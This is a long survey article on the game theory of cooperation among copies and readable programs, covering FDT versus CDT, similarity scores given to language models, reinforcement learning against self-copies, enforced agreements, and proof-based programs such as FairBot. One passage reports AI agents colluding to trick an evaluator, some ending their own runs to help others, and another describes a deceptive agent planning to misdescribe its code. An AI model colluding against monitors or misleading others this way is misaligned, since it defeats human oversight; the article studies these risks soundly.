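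$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

The second term is the payoff the agent would get if its partner acted the same way, and κ is the weight the agent gives this payoff. They found that these preferences are evolutionarily stable when κ equals the degree of assortment, which is the chance that a rare newcomer meets its own type. Pure selfishness corresponds to κ = 0, so it is stable when pairing is random.

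With Topper's payoffs, a partly moral agent weighs a loss of 3(1 − κ) points from cooperating against a gain of 3κ, so it cooperates if κ is above one half. An unconditional cooperator can also invade defectors if the degree of assortment, σ, is above one half, because 7σ + 1(1 − σ) is then more than 4. An agent with κ above one half behaves much like an FDT agent facing a likely copy, but it doesn't have to know anything about its partner, so a mimic has no sign to copy. This protection lasts only as long as something keeps similar agents together.

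### Does doing well make a choice rational?

Even if FDT agents earned more in every realistic population, it would not follow that they choose rationally. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains that who does better depends on what one holds fixed. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin someone who refuses to pay $1. An FDT agent refuses because agents who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. But someone who is already being blackmailed does better by paying. The FDT agent comes out ahead only if one also counts the blackmail it avoids. Schwarz adds that an environment could also punish FDT agents for being FDT agents.

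Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the charge that their examples reward irrationality. They accept that it would be unfair to reward agents for how they decide, such as for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. But a predictor responds only to what an agent will do, and any agent could act that way. By that standard, Topper's simulation isn't a fair test, because its FDT agents respond to a partner's type. The mimic succeeds because its type signal doesn't reliably indicate what it will do.

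A reader commenting on Schwarz's post argued that the situations in which FDT agents lose are rarer than those in which they gain. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average than selfish CDT agents, but preferred to judge a theory by its results across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. Schwarz admitted that there was no way to prove that this test was better. Average payoff is the relevant measure for determining which agents last in a population, whichever theory of rationality is right.

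Schwarz also suggests that a CDT agent with different preferences could get many of the same benefits. If it cares about its twin as much as about itself, it has a reason to cooperate without a new decision theory. With Topper's payoffs, caring more than half as much is enough, because the agent loses 3 points by cooperating and its twin gains 6. But such an agent also cooperates with defectors, who leave it with 1 point. It would still need assortment or a test for whom to care about, and mimics could exploit such a test.

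FDT also has a technical problem, because it requires an agent to work out what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output than it actually does. For a fixed mathematical function, that means reasoning from a false mathematical statement, and Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to assign probabilities on that basis. Topper avoids this problem by assuming that FDT agents who see the same signal act alike.

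### Cooperation from a single number

These theories apply naturally to AI systems, because many such systems are copies of each other or closely related. A system with full access to another's code could recognize very precisely whether the other decides the same way, but Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, showed that much less information can be enough for cooperation. In their model, two people each submit a policy to play on their behalf, and each policy receives only one number, a measure of how differently the two policies make the decision at hand.

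Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. Each player cooperates if the difference it observes between their policies is no higher than its own threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold by 0.1, it cooperates 20 percentage points less often, because its threshold is lower and the observed difference is larger. Its partner also observes the larger difference and cooperates 10 percentage points less often. The first player gains 0.2 × 1 from its own defections but loses 0.1 × 3 from its partner's, so it is worse off.

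The scheme deals with mimics by comparing the policies themselves, so one that is more prone to defect will register as different. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that with a suitable measure of difference, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. They also found conditions under which the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff.

Learning to cooperate this way is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks ended at or near mutual defection. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies gains nothing from doing so until its partner has such a policy too. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both exact copies and random opponents,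 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation, and the average score was −2.77. These networks had cooperated almost fully before they began training against each other, and lost some of that cooperation during the training.

### Language models that trust a similarity score

Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes when models are told how similar they are to the other player. They gave nine models, mostly inexpensive ones, a similarity score between 0% and 100% and sampled each decision ten times.

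Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o, an older model, chose fairly randomly at every score.

The models that cooperated mostly gave their own payoff as a reason, and rarely the total payoff of both players. Many treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, which leaves open what the other player does otherwise. With Topper's payoffs, if a dissimilar partner always defects, cooperating has the higher expected payoff once the score is above 50%. If it does the opposite of the agent, the score must be above 75%. Kundu and colleagues found both kinds of reasoning, the first more often. They also proved that in their prisoner's dilemma, universal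 cooperation is the only equilibrium if each player believes that a change in its own choice is more likely than not to go with the same change in the other's.

A score can justify cooperation only if it helps predict how the partner will choose. The researchers therefore told the models the score's source, which ranged from tests of moral reasoning to die rolls and coin tosses. The source made little difference. Only two of the five models in this test, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, generally identified the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when a random score reached 100%. A mimic would only need a high reported score to win cooperation from the other three models, even if it didn't resemble them.

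Models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. Kundu and colleagues measured similarity by how often models gave the same answers on a difficult exam of expert knowledge. The similarity scores were low, and when the models saw them they nearly always defected, with an average payoff of 1.02, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2. When the models judged their similarity themselves, after reading each other's answers and reasoning, they rated it much higher and averaged 1.62. Overestimating their similarity therefore raised their payoffs, but this works only as long as no partner exploits it.

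### Training against copies

Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, was among those that cooperated at high similarity scores. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) reports the effects of training it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that earn high rewards. During training, the model played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself. Cooperating lowered its own payoff by 1 and raised the other instance's by 2.

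For each game, the model produced 16 responses, and each response's score was its average payoff against the other 15. If 90% of a large group of responses cooperate, a cooperating response scores about 0.8 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1) and a defecting one about 1.8 (0.9 × 2). The training reinforces responses that beat the group's average, so it favours defection, even though every response would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. The training method compares acts while holding the behaviour of the model's other copies fixed, as a CDT agent does.

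The model's defection in these games was expected, but the training also changed its stated views on decision theory. Afterwards it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory, although none of the games had mentioned decision theory. On 130 questions about such problems, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, the model said yes in 18 of 20 trials, up from none before training. The note measured what the model said about decision theory, not how it behaved in other games, and the model's training was far more uniform than a commercial model's would be.

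Training would give a different result if developers rewarded each pair of copies for its total payoff, which would favour mutual cooperation. A reader of Redwood Research's blog pointed out that the result also changes if both copies use the same random draws. The copies then always choose alike, so neither can earn more by defecting while the other cooperates.

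## Binding agreements and programs that read each other

Two copies of an agent can rely on each other to cooperate because they decide alike. Agents with nothing in common can still cooperate if each makes its cooperation depend on the other's. Even a myopic best-responder cooperates when it faces a binding offer of this kind, because with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs it gets 3 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting.

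The difficulty is making the offer binding. Players can do this by agreeing on compensation before they play, or by having a program make the decision and letting the other side read its code.

### Deals with compensation

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models such deals in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b. Before play, a proposer offers a deal and pays ε to arrange it. If the partner accepts, the proposer cooperates, and a partner who defects anyway must pay the proposer δ in compensation. If the partner refuses, they don't play and both get 0. When two proposers meet, either may end up paying ε, so each pays ε/2 on average.

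The population also contains four other types:

- Unconditional cooperators accept any deal but never propose one.
- Defectors refuse every deal.
- False accepters accept a deal and then defect.
- Free-riding accepters cooperate if their partner proposes a deal, and otherwise defect.

If b is 2, c is 1, ε is 0.4 and δ is 2, the payoffs to the type in each row are:

| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | False accepter | Free-riding accepter |
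|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Cooperator** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **False accepter** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Free-riding accepter** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Han and colleagues compared the types in pairs to see which earns more when both are equally common. If newcomers either die out or take over completely, this comparison shows which type replaces the other more easily in a large population.

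Against free-riding accepters, a proposer's two payoffs add up to (b − c − ε/2) + (b − c − ε), while an accepter's add up to b − c. Against false accepters, the sums are (b − c − ε/2) + (δ − c − ε) for the proposer and b − δ for the false accepter. Proposers therefore come out ahead of both if

$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{2}{3}(b-c) \quad\text{and}\quad \delta > c + \tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon$$

Defectors are easier to beat, since proposers only need the arrangement's cost, ε, to be below 2(b − c). In the example, ε must be below 0.67, and when it is 0.4, the compensation, δ, must be above 1.3. If false accepters sometimes avoid paying, the average compensation must be above 1.3, so with δ at 2, proposers would have to collect it more than 65% of the time.

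Raising the compensation further makes little difference, because only false accepters pay it. Free-riding accepters honour their agreements but leave the cost of arranging them to others. Unconditional cooperators also avoid this cost and can always displace proposers, but defectors then exploit them, and proposers displace the defectors. When the cost of arranging deals is low, the population in Han and colleagues' simulations cycles through these strategies but consists of proposers most of the time.

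They also compared deals with punishment, where players give up points to penalise a defector without a prior agreement. With a similarly low cost to the punisher, the penalty had to be about 14 points to produce as much cooperation. When the cost was high, punishment worked better because it also penalised free-riding accepters, who defect when nobody offers them a deal.

Proposers can deal with free-riders by requiring partners to pay half of the arrangement cost and making no deal with those who refuse. This requirement triples the highest workable arrangement cost, from 2(b − c)/3 to 2(b − c), and lowers the compensation needed.

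### When free-riders are useful

Free-riding accepters can coexist with proposers in a large population. Accepters earn 1 from a proposer but nothing from each other, so they do best when they are rare. With the payoffs in the table, the population settles at 75% proposers and 25% accepters, and both types average 0.75. Cooperation fails only when two accepters meet, which happens in one meeting in sixteen.

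Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, found that whether these accepters help cooperation depends on when proposers pay for the agreement. If proposers pay only after the partner has accepted, they can keep defectors out without the accepters, who slightly reduce cooperation. If proposers must pay before the partner answers, for example by hiring a lawyer to draft the contract, defectors take over unless accepters are present.

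The payoffs suggest why. A proposer who pays in advance loses 0.4 whenever it meets a defector, so a few proposers can't invade a population of defectors. Accepters defect when nobody proposes a deal, so they earn the same as defectors and can spread among them, at least by chance. Once accepters exceed 40% of the population, a newly arrived proposer finds enough willing partners to earn more than everyone else. Extortioners can help win-stay-lose-shift get started in a similar way.

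In longer relationships, proposers pay once for many rounds of cooperation and don't need this help. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that accepters in these relationships mostly reduced cooperation. When players could defect and then apologise with only a small loss, accepters who did so came to dominate the population.

### Getting players to join

A penalty for breaking a deal has no effect on players who never make one. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) studies this problem in a model where an institution, rather than the partner, enforces the deal. A deal exists only if both players join, and they split a joining cost of ε. The institution can spend a budget of u per player on rewarding those who keep the deal or fining those who break it.

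With b = 2 and c = 1, rewards and fines are equally good at making players keep their word, and both need a budget u above 1. They differ in how high the cost of joining, ε, can be before players who stay out and defect have the advantage. With fines, the limit is 2 whatever the budget, because a player who never joins can't be fined. With rewards, the limit is 2 + 2u, which is 6 for a budget of 2.

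The institution can also use part of its budget to pay players who are willing to join. Suppose it spends 0.5 of a budget of 2 this way and keeps 1.5 for fines. The fines are still large enough to deter cheating, and Han's payoffs imply that the limit on the joining cost rises from 2 to 4. In the simulations, payments for joining improved cooperation more when the institution used fines than when it used rewards. Spending too much on these payments backfired because players joined for the payment and then defected.

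Occasional mistakes about whether to join a deal also helped. If every deal goes through, players who would cooperate even without one do as well as more careful players and can drift into the population. Mistakes leave some pairs without a deal, and unconditional cooperators do worse than careful players in those pairs.

Han's comparison assumes that a reward changes behaviour as much as a fine of the same size. However, when everyone complies, an institution must still pay rewards but has no fines to collect. A joining cost within the limits can also be too high to be worth paying. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player, so if joining costs a pair more than 2, they would be better off without the deal, even if rewards keep them in it.

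Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that commitment can evolve even when it harms the common good. Commitment can benefit everyone in a trust game, but in an ultimatum game it only gives one player a larger share of a fixed amount.

### Leaving after signing

*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) adds the option to walk away. If either player leaves, both get σ, which is more than they would get from mutual defection and less than from mutual cooperation. Players can leave whether or not they have made a deal.

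When deals carried no rewards or fines, the option to leave made players more willing to accept them but not more willing to cooperate. When deals had even a small cost, cooperation fell almost to zero and most players left. Being able to leave makes accepting a deal less risky, but nothing in such a deal makes cooperating better than defecting.

Song and Han then compared two rules for rewarding players who had made a deal. The strict rule rewards only those who cooperate, while the flexible rule rewards anyone who doesn't defect. When the payoff for leaving was small, a strict reward above about 0.75 was enough to move the population from defection to cooperation. Under the flexible rule, some players signed, collected the reward and left. A player who expects its partner to cooperate gets 1 + u for cooperating and σ + u for leaving, so the reward u doesn't affect that choice. Under the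 strict rule, the player gets only σ for leaving.

The strict rule produced more cooperation but not always higher total payoffs. When the reward was 0.5 or less and leaving had a high payoff, players often did better overall under the flexible rule.

### Programs as commitments

Compensation requires someone to enforce it. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move, so the commitment is in the code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004, defined as a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

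*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the usual payoffs, two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium even though the game lasts only one round. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

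Mimics can't exploit CliqueBot, because any program that behaves differently from it has different code. But CliqueBot defects even against programs that behave exactly as it does and differ only in a variable name or a blank line. For their programs to cooperate, two strangers would have to agree on every character in advance.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether a language model could write less fragile programs. They had DeepSeek-V3 independently write pairs of programs meant to cooperate with similar code. Over ten 20-round games, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. This is only weak evidence that comparing code works, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on rules such as tit-for-tat.

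### Proofs instead of copies

A program could instead work out what the other program will do. Running the other program is risky, since two programs that simulate each other may never finish. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed that programs search for mathematical proofs about each other's behavior. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

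FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator because it can easily prove that this opponent will cooperate. It defects against an unconditional defector because a sound proof system proves only true statements, so there is no proof that the defector will cooperate. For the same reason, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

It is less obvious what FairBot does against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like an endless regress. Let F be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If F has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so F is true. The proof system can follow that reasoning, so it can prove "if F has a proof, then F is true". By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The argument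 uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L has a proof, then F is true":

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof of F.
2. So if L has a proof, F has one too, and F is then true.
3. This is exactly what L means, so the first two steps amount to a proof of L.
4. Since L has a proof, F has one as well.

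Both copies find the proof and cooperate. The argument depends on what the programs do, so two FairBots with different source code can also cooperate.

FairBot gives up 2 points against an unconditional cooperator, which it could safely exploit. Bárász and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this loss. Like FairBot, it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, but it must also prove that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

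FairBot passes it, but proving so takes an extra step. FairBot would cooperate with a defector only if it found a proof of something false. PrudentBot must therefore establish that its proof system never proves anything false, and by Gödel's theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. PrudentBot runs the second test in a slightly stronger system, which assumes that the first is consistent. The first test then succeeds by Löb's theorem. With the usual payoffs, the results are:

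| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | cooperates, gets 3 | defects, gets 1 | cooperates, gets 3 | cooperates, gets 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | defects, gets 5 | defects, gets 1 | cooperates, gets 3 | cooperates, gets 3 |

PrudentBot's advantage depends on which other programs are present. Duclaux and colleagues include a program that cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. This program cooperates with FairBot-like programs, but it and PrudentBot defect against each other.

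### What changes when proofs must be short

These results assume that the programs can search for proofs of any length. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied programs with a limit on proof length. Their version of FairBot, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof within the limit that the other program will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, it still cooperates with a copy of itself.

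CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, seems more trusting but does worse. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though neither seems to have a reason to. A proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, so the statement that it defects is self-fulfilling in the same way as F, and by Löb's theorem it has a proof.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues solved this with a symmetry argument. In their proof system, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

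Duclaux and colleagues also corrected one of Critch and colleagues' examples, a program called DIMCID that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". DIMCID defects against everyone, including the unconditional cooperator that Critch and colleagues had expected it to cooperate with. Once DIMCID defects, "I cooperate" is false, which makes the conditional true whatever the opponent does, so the proof is again self-fulfilling.

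When proofs are limited in length, PrudentBot's second test requires a short proof that another program's proof search fails, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If one does, the limited PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy; otherwise, it defects against both. So it is still unknown whether a program with limited resources can exploit unconditional cooperators this way and still cooperate with these two programs.

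Duclaux and colleagues verified their results with a proof-checking program, which matters because intuition fails so often in this subject. The programs they studied are still theoretical, because searching through every proof up to the limit takes too much computation to be practical.

### Which readable programs survive together

Duclaux and colleagues put eight programs into one population, where each could read all the others. The payoffs were 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for its victim. Under the replicator dynamics, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Sometimes only DupocBot survived, but more often it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and a tit-for-tat program, which does whatever its opponent would do to an unconditional cooperator.

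These three types all earn 2 from each other, but not every mixture of them is stable. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, DupocBot has a share of at least one ninth. The payoffs explain this figure:

- If unconditional cooperators make up more than two thirds of the population, a defector averages more than 2 and can invade.
- Suppose they make up exactly two thirds and the tit-for-tat program the rest. A program that cooperates only with those who would cooperate even with a defector then averages 2.33, because it exploits the tit-for-tat program.
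- Replacing a third of the tit-for-tat programs with DupocBot brings that average down to 2, which removes the advantage.

A small share of careful programs can therefore protect a majority of naive ones. The protection isn't permanent. All three types earn the same, so chance could push the unconditional cooperators above two thirds. The results also depend on which programs are available. With one larger set of programs, only 97.5% of the simulated populations reached full cooperation.

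### How much the programs need to see

Most real agents can't read each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only the probability that it was facing each possible opponent. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing one it would normally cooperate with.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as the programs had more information about their opponents. When they required a probability of 80% before cooperating, removing 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent left only mutual defection, but removing 48% made full cooperation an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When they required only 50%, removing 14% of the uncertainty was enough, or 7% if the signal was based on code similarity. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

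The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes without randomising are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma that means mutual defection, because a program that defects can look the same as one that cooperates, which is also why mimics defeat a signal of type. Testing a program on sample inputs has this problem if the program can tell a test from a real encounter.

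Cooperation between programs can be bad for everyone else. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe have one system check or argue against another. If each system gains by reporting the other but both prefer that neither does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation means collusion. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports from August 2026 of AI agents working together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for others. The researchers suggest that designers of these safety methods should control how much AI systems can learn about each other. Their experiments support this for small programs with fixed rules but didn't include language models.

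### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied what happens when language models choose the programs. They first tested whether models could understand such code, using 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also scrambled nearly all other names in the code. Such a model could often recognise a cooperative program, but not with the certainty of a proof.

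They then had copies of Kimi K2, an earlier model than the one trained on twin dilemmas, write programs to play against each other. Each agent had one of three aims:

- Payoff-seeking agents simply tried to maximise their score.
- Cooperative agents tried to maximise their score by cooperating where possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent.
- Deceptive agents tried to maximise their score and could mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code.

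Each pair of agents played ten matches. Before each match, both agents saw the opponent's program from the previous match and wrote a new program, which could read the opponent's current code during play.

One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The other was the Coin Game, where two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour, so players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

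Agents of every type did best against cooperative opponents. Deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones to some extent but didn't score much higher than their opponents overall. One deceptive agent planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move, and told the programmer to describe it as a slightly improved simple rule. An opponent that trusted this description could be misled even if it was able to read the code.

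Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner fed the average payoffs into the replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, payoff-seeking agents took over whatever the starting mix. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write, whereas the Coin Game has no equally simple way to reciprocate cooperation.

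Reading the opponent's code during play may have contributed little to this result, since the programs did it most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to past moves. Each pairing had only ten runs. All the agents used the same model, and another model might produce different stable populations.

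## Which mixtures of agents last

The programs that the language models wrote converged on variants of tit-for-tat, which keeps defectors out once it is common. But it can't keep out unconditional cooperators, and if enough of them enter, defectors can return.

### How naive cooperators let defectors in

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, the type in each row scores:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a defector |
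|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

While there are no defectors, the shares of the first two types drift by chance. If unconditional cooperators make up a share z of the population, a lone defector earns an average of 14(1 − z) + 50z = 14 + 36z, and everyone else gets 30. The defector therefore earns more than the others once z passes 4/9.

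As soon as defectors are present, tit-for-tat earns more than unconditional cooperation, by 9 points for every meeting with a defector. An outbreak of defection therefore removes the naive cooperators who made it possible. If a handful of defectors enter a population of the other two types, the replicator dynamics give:

| Unconditional cooperators at the start | Defectors at their peak | Unconditional cooperators afterwards |
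|---|---|---|
| 40% | die out at once | 40% |
| 50% | 3% | 38% |
| 60% | 21% | 26% |
| 80% | 79% | under 1% |
| 90% | 100% | none |

Let u be the number of unconditional cooperators per tit-for-tat player, u₀ its starting value, and v the number of defectors per tit-for-tat player. The population then follows the path

$$v = 16 - 2u - (16 - 2u_0)\left(\frac{u_0}{u}\right)^{1/9}$$

If u₀ is below 8, v rises and then returns to zero. If u₀ is above 8, meaning that unconditional cooperators start with more than 8/9 of the population, v grows without limit and too few tit-for-tat players are left to recover.

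After a smaller outbreak of defection, the population starts drifting towards unconditional cooperation again. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) describes simulations from 2005 by Imhof and colleagues, in which finite populations went from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. Nearly all the time, the populations consisted mostly of tit-for-tat players.

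Naive cooperators also make recovery harder. When everyone else defects, tit-for-tat needs about 6% of the population to get ahead. If another 10% always cooperate and never change, tit-for-tat needs 17%, because those cooperators give 50 points to every defector they meet.

### What steadies the mix, and what doesn't

Toupo and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat may lower a player's score, since the player has to keep track of what its partner did. Suppose it loses k points in each encounter. Unconditional cooperators then no longer need luck to spread. The two types score the same only if a share k/9 of the population defects, because tit-for-tat's caution then makes up for the lost points. When k is 0.9, the population balances at 53% tit-for-tat, 37% unconditional cooperators and 10% defectors, but any disturbance sets off widening swings that end with defectors taking over. Toupo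 and colleagues found that defectors also win in an endless version of the game, however small k is, as long as it is above zero.

They then added mutation, a small chance that one type's offspring belong to another type. For some combinations of cost and mutation rate, the population settled into a permanent cycle with a good deal of cooperation. Any one of the six possible mutations could produce such a cycle, even the one that turned tit-for-tat players into unconditional cooperators. With only that mutation, a population of defectors was also stable, so cooperation still depended on the starting mix.

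A small inflow of defectors can also help tit-for-tat survive. *Evolutionary games on minimally structured populations* (2007) models a population divided into many local groups with some movement between them. Defectors arriving from groups where cooperation had collapsed kept unconditional cooperators from displacing tit-for-tat in other groups.

Longer relationships help tit-for-tat get started much more than they protect it afterwards. With n rounds, a lone defector outscores the others once unconditional cooperators exceed (n − 2)/(2n − 2) of the population. This threshold is 1/4 for three rounds and 4/9 for ten, and it never exceeds 1/2. Even when players know which round is last, defection need not be permanent. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) describes populations in which slow drift brought lost strategies back and cooperation revived.

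Assortment, where agents meet their own type more often than chance, has a larger effect. If agents meet their own type with an extra probability σ and otherwise meet someone at random, tit-for-tat can invade defectors however small its initial share, once σ is above 1/21, or about 5%. At σ = 0.2, the population can tolerate up to 58% unconditional cooperators instead of 44%. At σ = 0.5, tit-for-tat is unnecessary, because a defector among unconditional cooperators meets other defectors too often to profit.

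Small groups both lose and regain their protection sooner. In a group of 100 tit-for-tat players, a single unconditional cooperator has a 1 in 45 chance of drifting past the 4/9 mark, compared with 1 in 4,445 in a group of 10,000. But tit-for-tat can also spread by chance from a single player among defectors past its own threshold. *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations* finds that for an intermediate number of rounds, a single tit-for-tat player is more likely to take over than a single player of either other type.

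These results all depend on which strategies can enter. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) describes a simulation that began with 99 randomly chosen strategies and one close to tit-for-tat. Strategies close to constant defection spread first, and then the near-tit-for-tat strategy displaced them. Much later, a more generous version that sometimes forgives a defection replaced it.

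### A minority that never changes

So far, every type could disappear. Suppose instead some agents keep their strategy no matter what they earn. If the share committed to tit-for-tat is above its invasion threshold of 1/17, universal defection can't last, and the other agents will switch to tit-for-tat.

Most research on committed minorities concerns one-shot games, in which the committed agents, usually called zealots, simply cooperate. Their effect depends on how everyone else chooses. Myopic best-responders in a prisoner's dilemma defect however many zealots there are. In Mailath's team of workers, high effort is the better choice only if the chance of a hard-working partner is above 3/5. Zealots must therefore make up 60% of the team if nobody else works hard at first, but only 20% if half the others do.

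Agents who copy each other are easier to influence, because they sometimes copy a zealot who earns less than they do. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, studied a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 1, a lone defector gets T, and every other outcome pays 0. Ordinary players copy someone from the whole population, with a preference for high earners. The strength of that preference is w, from 0 (payoffs don't matter) to 1. If there are y zealots for every ordinary player, everyone ends up cooperating when

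$$T \le 1 + \frac{y}{w}$$

| Lone defector's payoff (T) | Weight on payoffs (w) | Zealots needed per 100 ordinary players |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 0.1 | 15 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 150 |

Fewer zealots still have some effect. With T at 1.5 and w at 1, ten zealots per 100 ordinary players keep 20 of the 100 cooperating. The results were much the same when the zealots cooperated unconditionally only 90% of the time.

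Masuda defends a low w by citing experiments in which people failed to copy the most successful player about 30% of the time. Those experiments seem a fair reason to rule out very strong selection, but they don't establish a w as low as 0.1. The game is also milder than the usual prisoner's dilemma, because a player facing a defector gets the same payoff from cooperating as from defecting.

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, looked for a tipping point, where a few more zealots produce a sudden jump in cooperation. In their model, two players compare payoffs and one may copy the other. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is the better reply to cooperation, they found a tipping point at about 8 zealots per 100 ordinary players when payoffs had little influence on copying. The tipping point was about 40 per 100 when that influence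 was ten times as strong, and they found none when it was a hundred times as strong.

Under the same copying rule, well-mixed populations playing a prisoner's dilemma had no tipping point. Zealots raised cooperation gradually if payoffs had little influence, and hardly at all otherwise. A tipping point did appear in networks where a few agents have very many neighbours, with cooperation rising sharply once zealots passed about 25% of the population. One also appeared under a rule equivalent to the replicator dynamics, for which Cardillo and Masuda report a threshold of about 0.3 in all the games they studied. A single figure for a "critical mass" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the copying rule.

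Zealots can even reduce cooperation among the others. In the shared-kitchen game, where everyone would rather someone else cleaned, people do equally well by cleaning or shirking when one person in six cleans. If 10% of the population always cleans, the share of the others who clean falls from 17% to 7%, and the total stays at one in six. Cardillo and Masuda found this drop when selection was strong, but zealots increased cooperation in this game too when selection was weak.

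### Machines as the committed minority

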